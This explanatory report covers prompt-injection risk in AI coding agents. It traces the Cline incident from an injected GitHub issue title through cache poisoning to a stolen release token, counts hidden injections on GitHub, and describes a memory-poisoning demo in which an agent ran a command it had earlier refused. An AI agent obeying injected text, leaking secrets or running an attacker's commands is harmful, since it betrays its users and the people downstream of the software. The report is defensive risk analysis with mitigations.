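Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild Continue's filter in two days, or about 16 hours. If each separate patch takes three hours and the rebuilt filter prevents 80% of bypasses, the work would save more time than it took by the seventh bypass report. The two-day estimate may well be too low, since a volunteer would also have to test the filter on different systems and answer complaints about extra prompts. If the work took 60 hours, it would break even after 25 reports.

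OpenClaw probably passed both figures, with 77 advisories about its allowlist and approvals by mid-April, though a better filter would not have prevented all of them. A small harness that gets one report a month in total might not see seven bypasses of its filter for years, so its maintainers could reasonably conclude that patching takes less of their time than a redesign. But the formula includes only the maintainers' hours. Attackers can use a bypass that nobody has reported, so the redesign may be worthwhile for users long before it saves the maintainers any work.

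The size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it repairs the design. Fixing the sender checks took little more than a deletion, whereas OpenClaw's patch for a container escape added 691 lines and removed six. Before the patch, the harness passed container settings along unchecked and relied on the container software's defaults. The new code checks them, but partly against a list of forbidden folders that someone has to keep complete.

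Redesigns can also introduce flaws. To fix one weakness in its approval system, OpenClaw tied each approval to the exact command, removed an older, looser way of matching approvals, and refused to run anything when the details were missing, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows*. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) rates that weakness at only 2.6, so the maintainers made structural repairs even for a low-scoring flaw. But version 2026.3.1, which hardened the approvals further, changed how some commands ran, and a user could approve one command while a different script ran. The next version fixed this, according to OSV's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026).

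### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Better filters make attacks less likely to succeed. Isolation, narrower permissions and safer defaults can reduce the harm from attacks that do succeed, which is useful because nobody can stop every injection.

Isolation usually means running commands in a container. Adversa AI had SWE-agent run a command that deletes everything it can reach. It destroyed only the disposable container and left a test file on the host machine unchanged. When the researchers turned off the container in SWE-agent and OpenHands, harmful commands ran on the host. A container also can't protect what the user puts inside it, such as the real project folder or cloud account passwords.

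Narrower permissions can leave a hijacked agent with fewer credentials to steal. Adversa AI suggests starting the agent with a temporary home folder that contains no stored keys or passwords. A hijacked agent could still damage the project, and Adversa AI did not measure how much harm this approach prevents.

Safe defaults matter because many people never change the settings. As an invented example, suppose isolation removes 90% of the harm for anyone who uses it, and all users face the same risk. If 10% of users turn it on themselves, it removes 9% of the total harm. If it is on by default and 60% keep it, it removes 54%. No study seems to have measured the reduction in harm among real users. The closest evidence is from Adversa AI's tests of a few agents, where changing one setting often determined whether the attack worked.

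Akhond and colleagues grouped the 543 pieces of advice they had collected about OpenClaw into seven kinds of defence and concluded that a secure installation needs several layers. But two volunteers would have to maintain every layer they add, and OpenClaw's container has had dozens of advisories of its own.

### When a quick patch is right

Maintainers have good reason to patch a single bypass first if attackers can already see it. A 16-hour redesign would take four weeks at four hours a week, leaving users exposed throughout. Qi and colleagues point out that a complete fix can take days or months, and that a temporary measure is less likely to disrupt the rest of the program. OpenClaw's three allowlist patches in February are easy to defend on these grounds.

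However, anyone can read a quick patch, so attackers can see which part of the code was weak and look for the same mistake nearby. The data from Qi and colleagues include the interval between the first and last patch for 518 incomplete fixes. The interval was more than a day for 35% of them and more than 30 days for 7%. Maintainers who patch quickly should therefore search for other ways to exploit the flaw before they return to features or lesser bugs.

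Maintainers can also make the quick patch broader than the reported attack. In Chamilo, an online learning platform, attackers could upload a dangerous file and run it. The maintainers first blocked direct access to the upload folder, which took little code and did not require them to recognise every dangerous file. They added a proper check on uploads 16 days later. A harness maintainer could similarly turn off automatic approval for a tool until its filter is fixed. Users would see more approval prompts, but the change would cover bypasses that nobody had reported yet.

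## The Cline case: a report unanswered for 39 days

A project can turn off a risky feature in minutes, but only after someone reads the report. The startup that owns the coding agent Cline removed a vulnerable bot from Cline's GitHub repository on February 9, 2026, about half an hour after the security researcher Adnan Khan described the flaw publicly. Khan had reported it privately 39 days earlier. An attacker exploited the flaw in the meantime, and eight days after the fix somebody published an unauthorized release of Cline.

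The flaw was in a bot that Cline's maintainers used to run the project, not in the harness that people install. Taking control of the bot was still an agent hijack, because it read text from strangers and could run commands. The harness's users were the people most at risk.

### From an issue title to a release

On December 21, 2025, the maintainers added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude Code to answer new GitHub issues. As Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection*, anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and the issue's title went directly into the model's prompt. The bot could run shell commands and edit files, although it needed to do little more than read code and post replies. A title worded as an instruction could therefore lead the model to run an attacker's software. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, and the model followed the instruction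 every time.

The bot's job had limited GitHub permissions and directly exposed only one secret, the key for using Anthropic's model. But two other arrangements let an attacker get from that job to Cline's releases.

GitHub can cache files from one automated job so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Jobs on a project's main branch share this cache, so a job with few permissions can leave altered files for a job with more. Cline's nightly release job used the cache and also held the access tokens for publishing new versions. An attacker who altered the cached files could run code inside that job and copy the tokens.

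The other was how much those tokens could do. Anyone who stole the tokens for nightly releases, which are test versions, could also publish an update for ordinary users. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both test and ordinary versions.

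Other projects had bots like Cline's. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in workflows at Google and GitHub, and Google changed its workflows after the researchers reported the problem.

Khan recommended giving the bot fewer tools, keeping cached files out of release jobs and using separate credentials for test versions. Turning off the bot would remove the immediate risk while the maintainers made these changes.

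### Five messages and an attack

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting feature and emailed Cline's listed security contact the same day. He emailed a Cline developer on January 8 and sent the chief executive a direct message on January 18. He sent a last email on February 7 and received only a ticket number in reply.

The attack came while the report was still unanswered. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructs it from public archives of GitHub activity. On January 28 (the evening of January 27 in the United States), someone using an account named to resemble GitHub's own automation opened an issue with an injected instruction in its title. The issue was closed about five minutes later, with its title changed to "user error". Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that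 Khan recognised as a sign of a tampered cache.

The attacker probably learned of the flaw from Khan, who had tested it on January 2 in a public copy of the repository. Anyone following his GitHub activity could have seen the test issues. A private copy would have been safer. The attacker can't have got the idea from Khan's blog post, which was published 12 days after the attack.

The attack came 27 days after the report. Four of Khan's five messages arrived before the attack, so a prompt answer to any of them could have prevented the theft.

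After Khan published on February 9, the maintainers removed the bot, stopped using cached files in release jobs that held credentials, and began replacing the credentials.

### The token that still worked

On February 10, an anonymous person told Khan they had working Cline credentials for npm and Open VSX, one of the extension stores. Khan forwarded the message to Cline. Cline answered the next day that it had revoked every publishing token, and that it had checked all releases from December 21 to February 9 and found no unauthorized ones.

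This time Cline read the warning promptly but reached the wrong conclusion. On February 9 somebody had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked. Cline could have discovered this by testing the exposed token, but not by checking past releases. It later told Khan, "You were right", and admitted it should have investigated more carefully.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw. According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, partly because it hadn't come through Cline's usual automated process. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated version 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

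Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The bot no longer existed by then, so the attacker must have obtained the token earlier. Bargury attributes the theft and the release to the same person, probably a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The link is plausible, but nobody has identified the account's owner.

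### What the low severity rating covers

The public advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), has a low severity rating and no CWE label. It covers only version 2.3.0 and the unwanted installation. It mentions a compromised token but not the bot, the cache or prompt injection, so a researcher searching advisories for agent hijacks would probably miss it.

A low rating is defensible for what the release did. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline's own program was unchanged. Likhith warned that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to a machine. But Plate (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the release neither installed nor started that service, and likens the attack to a prank.

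Others rated the incident much higher. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates the same release critical, and Bargury objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". Much of this disagreement is about whether to rate the damage the package did or the damage it could have done. The package did little, but whoever published it could have published almost anything instead.

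StepSecurity's estimate of about 4,000 downloads seems reasonable. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on February 17, which averages about 4,650 every eight hours. The bad release was available on a Tuesday, during working hours in Europe and much of the Americas, so total downloads may have been above average, but some would have been of older or test versions.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because an automated build system may download a package many times. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog headline that counts each download as a separate machine. Some installations did occur, though. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in new copies of OpenClaw that day.

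The potential harm was far greater. A malicious update to Cline's editor extension could have run with each developer's permissions and read their passwords and code. Cline had announced 5 million installs, 1,250 times the number of downloads, though installs, like downloads, overstate the number of people. In 2025 Cline advertised 3.8 million installs and 1.1 million daily users, and even the number of daily users is 275 times the number of downloads.

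The attacker probably could not have reached all those people on February 17. Cline found no unauthorized extension releases, and only the npm token is known to have still worked after Cline changed its credentials. Extension users were most at risk between the theft and February 9, when the attacker may also have had the extension tokens. People who installed version 2.3.0 were protected mainly because the attacker chose a harmless package.

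### Earlier reports to Cline

Cline had missed reports before. Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes a flaw reported on May 29, 2025, which let a hijacked agent leak a user's files through images in the chat window. After the report had gone unanswered for 35 days, someone complained in a public GitHub issue that nobody was looking at vulnerability reports. The issue was closed the same day, but there was still no fix more than 90 days after the original report.

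The security company Mindgard had a similar experience that August. *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) describes four flaws that Mindgard's researchers found in two days. Three, which Mindgard considered critical, could let an attacker hijack Cline when a user asked it to examine a malicious project. In one, text in the project caused the model to mark dangerous commands as safe, so the harness ran them without asking the user. The fourth was a minor leak in which an error message revealed the maker of a model that Cline was offering under another name.

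Mindgard reported all four flaws on August 27 and sent three more emails without getting an answer. On October 28 it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cline, and Cline's vice president of engineering replied the next day. Mindgard then sent three more messages about the flaws and its plans to publish, but got no reply.

| Report to Cline | Wait | What came just before the response |
|---|---|---|
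| Embrace The Red, May 2025 | No fix after more than 90 days | A public complaint led only to a closed issue |
| Mindgard, August 2025 | 63 days to a reply | LinkedIn post |
| Khan, January 2026 | 39 days to a fix, 40 to a reply | Blog post |

In all three cases, private messages had failed, but publicity got a reaction within a day. This gives researchers a reason to publish early, even though publishing an unfixed flaw also informs attackers.

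### Failed intake or low ranking?

A report can go unanswered because nobody able to act on it assessed it (failed intake), or because somebody assessed it and put other work first (low ranking). Outsiders can't tell which happened from the silence alone.

The evidence about Khan's report points mostly to failed intake. Nobody asked him a question, disputed the severity or said that a fix would have to wait. The repair also took so little work that a sensible ranking is very unlikely to have delayed it for 39 days. If there was a 1% yearly chance of a harmful update reaching 100,000 machines, at $1,000 each, the expected loss would be $1 million a year. If turning off the bot took half an hour and removed the risk, the work was worth $2 million an hour. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the work would still be worth $2,000 an hour, more than fixing the missing login check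 in the earlier example. Cline would have lost the bot's help with issues, but it had managed without it until December 21.

Mindgard's experience supports the same reading. Mindgard waited just as long for a reply about the minor leak, which didn't involve prompt injection, as it did about the three hijacks. If Cline had been setting aside hijacks in particular, it would probably have answered about the leak sooner.

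Cline's October reply is the best evidence that it ranked the hijacks low. It had already dealt with the leak, but for the hijacks it promised only better documentation and guidance, so it seemed to have fixed the trivial problem and left the serious ones to its users. However, the leak had become harmless once Cline announced which model it was using, and the three attacks no longer worked when Mindgard repeated its tests two days after the reply. A better model may have been responsible, since the agent recognised the injected instruction in at least one test, but Mindgard never learned what Cline had changed.

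Somebody at Cline may have read Khan's report in January and put it aside. In its February 11 message, Cline called its response time "unacceptable" but didn't explain what had gone wrong. Bargury writes that Cline knew about the flaw from January 1, but the public evidence shows only that Khan sent the report. Cline's internal records could show whether anyone read it in January.

A better scoring scheme doesn't help if nobody opens the report. Making two people responsible for checking the inbox, or simply turning on GitHub's notifications, would help more.

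Failed intake delays every kind of report, but the delay costs users more when the risk is larger. In the earlier example, the login check had an expected loss of $6,000 a year and the hijack $40,000, so leaving both reports unread for 39 days would cost users about $640 and $4,270. A project that doesn't read its reports can therefore leave people badly exposed to a hijack without ever ranking it too low.

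Whoever closed the public complaint in July 2025 had been told that nobody was reading the reports, and a vice president had been in touch with Mindgard two months before Khan wrote. Cline still left the problem unsolved, which suggests that the failure wasn't simply bad luck and that Cline gave too little priority to security reports in general. It doesn't show that Cline thought hijacks mattered less than other flaws.

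The case is also weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Even if Cline had been picked at random, one failure in one project would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%, using a 95% confidence interval. Cline was not a random choice, because the case became famous by ending in an attack. The two reports from 2025 add little to the sample, since they went to the same company.

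### What Cline changed

On February 11, Cline promised to promptly handle reports sent through GitHub or to its security inbox. It had already removed the bot and promised stricter limits on any future bot.

The advisory says that npm releases now use short-lived credentials tied to an approved GitHub job. Plate found that Cline already had this arrangement, known as trusted publishing, when the attack happened, but npm still accepted ordinary tokens as well. To close that gap, maintainers must also block those tokens, and the advisory doesn't say whether Cline's maintainers did.

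Some evidence suggests that Cline now answers faster. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) describes a flaw in Kanban, Cline's tool for managing agents' tasks, that let any website a developer visited send commands to a running agent. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.6 (OSV, *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2*, 2026). Cline fixed it before Layani published in May, and he told Infosecurity Magazine that the team "responded very quickly" (*Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Neither Layani's paper nor the magazine article gives the date he reported the flaw, so his wait can't be compared with Khan's 39 days.

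Cline also has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page that invites people to report flaws. The page is useful, but Cline already had a security address in January, and nobody answered the report.

In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026) recorded nearly the same mistake in another Cline component, the Hub dashboard. Cline may have missed it when fixing Kanban, or may have found it by looking for similar mistakes. Both flaws came from a missing check on who was connecting, which has an obvious fix. Cline's handling of them is reasonable evidence of whether it reads its reports, but not of how it ranks a hijack that uses only the tools a user has allowed.

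## How often agents are hijacked outside the laboratory

The attack on Cline shows that somebody will hijack a real project's agent, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. A maintainer who ranks hijacks low because they seem improbable is relying on a probability that hardly anyone had measured before 2026.

People who call hijacks common or rare may also be talking about different quantities:

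1. How often attackers try.
2. How often an attempt succeeds.
3. How often a success causes harm.
4. How many people one success reaches.

The probability in an expected-loss estimate depends on attempts, successes and harm, but a count of injected instructions measures only attempts and a benchmark measures only how often they succeed. The number of people reached determines the blast radius.

### Hidden instructions on GitHub

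In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) for prompt injection attempts. Their data covers every public issue and pull request created from June through September 2026, plus a partial archive going back to August 2025. They also searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

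The researchers looked for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent still receives. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source. An earlier keyword search had returned 123 matches, of which 116 were false alarms, many of them ordinary phrases or discussions of prompt injection. Two language models narrowed 4.9 million items with hidden text to 13,141. More than half of these contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 addressed an AI agent.

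| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% |

That is one attack in 3.3 million items. The monthly number of attacks showed no clear trend from June to September. June had the most, with 15, but one account posted 11 of those on a single day.

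Attackers often chose their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 were aimed at an agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues, and 19 were in repositories belonging to six large companies. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the project's configuration. One attack, in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden instructions for the project's bot to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

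Attackers most often tried to steal secrets (19 attacks). In another 16 attacks, they tried to get the agent to do something for them, and in eight they tried to change its verdict on an issue or pull request. The 11 attacks from one account were bait issues in the owner's own repositories, with instructions for any agent working on them to star all of the owner's projects.

Apart from the bait issues, nearly all the attacks came from accounts with no connection to the project. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years, so most were not throwaways. Some may belong to researchers or bounty hunters. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because the services can receive real secrets, but left out 11 harmless attempts that were clearly tests.

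Attacks in READMEs were also rare. The researchers found four, consisting of two distinct attacks and a copy of each. One was an instruction for language models to buy a project's tokens, added by the project's lead developer. The rate of one attack per 500,000 READMEs was higher than the rate for issues, but two distinct attacks are too few for a reliable estimate. A separate search of 250,000 READMEs in new repositories found none.

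On November 10, agents could still read 34 of the 43 attacks, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the text, although removing it takes a minute or so and could help contain an attack. Maintainers may not have noticed the text, because GitHub doesn't display it, and some projects may already strip it before their agents see it.

### What the count misses

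The study counted only hidden text, so it would have left out the attack on Cline, the best-known hijack of an open-source project's agent. In that case, the attacker put the instruction in an issue's visible title. The study also didn't cover commit messages, code or the instruction files that agents read. Its coverage of comments was thin because the archive that supplied them had become very incomplete by August 2026. The language models may also have missed some attacks.

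The true rate is therefore higher, but nobody knows by how much. If hidden text accounted for only 1% of attacks on GitHub, the rate would be one in 33,000 items.

According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything Check Point observed in May. Detections of short ones stayed broadly level. Long prompts often include web pages, documents and output from other tools, so the company thinks indirect injection is becoming a practical threat.

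Check Point published the same fivefold rise next to a list of its products that block prompt injection, so it has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious. Its detections are also unconfirmed. In the GitHub study, reviewers checked 1,019 items that a model had labelled as attacks and confirmed only 32 (3%). If Check Point's detector were equally unreliable, the share of prompts that were real attacks would fall from 1% to about one in 3,200. That would still be roughly a thousand times the GitHub rate, although the two figures cover very different kinds of text.

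Attempts are much more common where the person writing the text has something to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite one study that found hidden injections in about 1% of résumés and another that found about 13 per million pages on the open web. Many of the instructions on web pages are meant for marketing or sabotage rather than theft. Check Point Research also describes 50 cases, found by Microsoft, of companies using "Summarize with AI" links to make an AI system remember them as trustworthy. A harness that screens job applications could therefore receive injected text every week, while one that reads only its owner's private code might not receive any for years.

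### From an attempt to harm

Nakibly and Babo also tested the 43 attacks by giving each one to five current models acting as the kind of agent it targeted. They recorded the models' tool calls without running them. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, a small, fast model, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). The other four models carried out none, but zero successes in 43 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

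Small models suit a bot that has to read every new issue, so the most vulnerable model in the test may also be commonly used for this task. The resistant models sometimes failed in another way. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the attack but left the issue unsorted.

The test gave each model only one chance to respond, so it may understate what a patient attacker can do. In a demonstration by Check Point Research, an ordinary Discord user slowly filled an OpenClaw agent's long-term memory with notes that it came to trust. The agent then ran a command that gave the attacker control of the machine. It had refused the same command before the attacker altered its memory.

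Even a successful attack may do little harm. In four of the eight successes, the model only applied the wrong labels to an issue or pull request. In the others, it ran the attacker's commands, some of which printed or sent out information about the system.

The table shows how much the four quantities matter. It assumes that each agent reads 5,000 documents a year, that half of successful attacks cause harm, and that each victim loses $1,000. The first two columns use the GitHub attack rate, and all three use the attack success rate for the weakest model.

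| | One user's agent | Project's bot, average risk | Project's bot, one attack a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks met each year | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Chance that a success causes harm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People harmed | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected loss each year | $0.14 | $570 | $380,000 |

The bot in the last two columns is assumed to hold credentials that let an attacker reach all 4,000 users, much as Cline's did indirectly. If attackers target that project once a year, the expected loss is far above the $40,000 for hijack B in the earlier example. A better model, hijacked by only 1% of attacks, would reduce the expected loss to $20,000, still more than three times the loss from the missing login check.

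A prominent project could plausibly face one attack a year, since the Gemini CLI repository received four between March and August. A little-known harness is probably much closer to the middle column. Its maintainers could reasonably rank this risk below the login check, unless their bot reads far more text or they know someone has targeted them.

Taking credentials away from bots that read strangers' text would reduce the harm in both cases. Nakibly and Babo recommend this and also suggest removing hidden text from outsiders. In their test, removing all HTML comments stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. But it would break the hidden notes that some projects use to coordinate their own agents, and it wouldn't stop an instruction in a visible title.

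### How small chances add up

An agent that reads thousands of documents has thousands of chances to meet an attack. If each document has the same independent chance q of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one hijack in n documents is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table compares an agent that reads 20 documents each working day with one that reads 200. Its first row combines the GitHub attack rate with the 19% success rate, and the other rows are hypothetical.

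| Chance of a hijack per document | 5,000 documents a year | 50,000 documents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 99% |

If each document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hijacking the agent, the busier agent is almost certain to be hijacked within a year. At the measured GitHub rate, even that agent has only a 0.3% yearly chance. Anyone who argues that repeated exposure makes a hijack likely therefore needs evidence about the chance per document as well as the number of documents.

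Maintainers may have good reason to expect a hijack among their users even when each user's own risk is very low. Suppose 4,000 people use the harness and each person's agent reads 5,000 documents a year, for a total of 20 million. Even if only 1 in 18 million documents led to a hijack, the maintainers should expect about one hijack a year, and the chance of at least one would be about 67%.

These calculations fail if the attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent meets 100 attacks in a year and the average success rate is 1%. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But the attacks might all use the same trick, which works every time on 1% of agents and never on the rest. Then the chance that a given agent is hijacked is only 1%, although an agent that is vulnerable to the trick is hijacked 100 times.

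Real attempts look far from independent. One account posted about a quarter of the 43 attacks, and many of the others targeted a few prominent projects. Users of the same harness also share its defaults, and many use the same model, so an attack that works on one user's agent will probably work on others. Injected text in a popular package could reach thousands of agents on the same day.

Shared weaknesses don't change the expected number of hijacks, but they cluster them in time. Instead of the steady trickle of incidents that independent attempts would produce, which a project could learn from, it might see nothing for years and then have a mass compromise. People who judge by experience tend to discount risks that follow this pattern.

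### Confirmed attacks and demonstrations

*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, August 2026) reported that prompt injection still ranked first on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. Attackers have exploited open-source AI tools, but most of the known cases didn't depend on misleading a model.

| Target | What attackers did | Prompt injection? |
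|---|---|---|
| Cline's repository | Hijacked a bot; somebody later used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized release | Yes |
| Langflow, a tool for building agents | Exploited a new flaw 20 hours after its disclosure | No |
| marimo, a programming notebook | First tried to exploit a new flaw 9 hours after the advisory | No |
| Ray, which spreads AI computations over many machines | Took over unsecured installations to mine cryptocurrency | No |

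*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) gives the Langflow and marimo times. Check Point Research reports the Ray attacks and also describes a worm that planted itself in Claude Code and other coding agents. The worm used the agents to stay on a machine, which is different from getting in through injected text.

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In May 2025 it added CVE-2025-3248, a missing login check in Langflow. CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE number and a clear remedy. A hijack that uses permitted tools may have neither, so attackers may have used it even if the catalogue doesn't list it.

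These cases give maintainers a good reason to fix missing login checks quickly. They are less useful for comparing how often the two kinds of attack happen, because hijacks are harder to detect.

Researchers' demonstrations far outnumber real attacks and are easy to mistake for them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes one from July in which a browser extension forged a user's click and made Claude's browser assistant read private email. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes another, in which a researcher at the security company Aikido got a bot in Google's Gemini CLI repository to leak its credentials. Google patched that flaw within four days.

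A demonstration proves only that an attack is possible, but real attempts sometimes follow. Aikido disclosed its work in December 2025, and the first of the four hidden attacks in the same repository appeared in March 2026. The attackers may or may not have got the idea from Aikido.

### How soon attacks follow a disclosure

The probability of an attack may rise soon after a flaw becomes public. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, whom Willison (2026) describes as a Cambridge professor and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, publicly proposed a fix for a flaw in cohttp, a web library. The flaw could let someone request files outside the folder that a server was meant to share. About ten minutes after he proposed the fix, his own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw, apparently in response.

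Automated scanners constantly send similar requests to websites, so the timing could be a coincidence. But Madhavapeddy had already shown how little an attacker would need. He told an AI agent roughly what kind of mistake to look for, and it found several related problems and wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

Lbath and colleagues found no such speed-up in public records. Among flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend.

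Both findings can be correct because they measure different intervals. Suppose a maintainer proposes a fix on Monday at 9:00 and probes begin at 9:10. The CVE record appears on Friday, and CISA lists the flaw the following Monday. The catalogue data would show a delay of three days, even if the probes had begun on Thursday instead. A probe also isn't a successful attack. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that somebody exploited it, and most flaws are never listed.

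The dates differ too. The catalogue figures for 2026 cover records published up to mid-July, about a month before Madhavapeddy saw the probes.

According to Lbath and colleagues, the security company Mandiant reports that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, so on average the first attack now comes before the patch. This average is a mean, which a few extreme cases can change a lot. For example, delays of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 300 days have a mean of 62 and a median of 3. If the longest delay falls to 5 days, the mean drops to 3 and the median doesn't change.

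Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues miss. They also think defenders may have kept up with the larger number of flaws. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

A small project is safest assuming that somebody will read a public fix immediately. In the earlier example, the missing login check cost users about $115 in expected losses for each week it stayed open, compared with about $770 for hijack B. If a public fix raised the chance of an attack on the login flaw to 10% in the following week, the expected loss for that week would be $2,000. The project should then publish the release before doing any work on B, so it makes sense to keep the fix private until the release is ready.

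If a hijack uses only permitted tools, attackers can copy the wording of a published demonstration even though they have no patch to study. Maintainers can't stop this by releasing a fix, so they should have a containment step in place before the demonstration becomes public.
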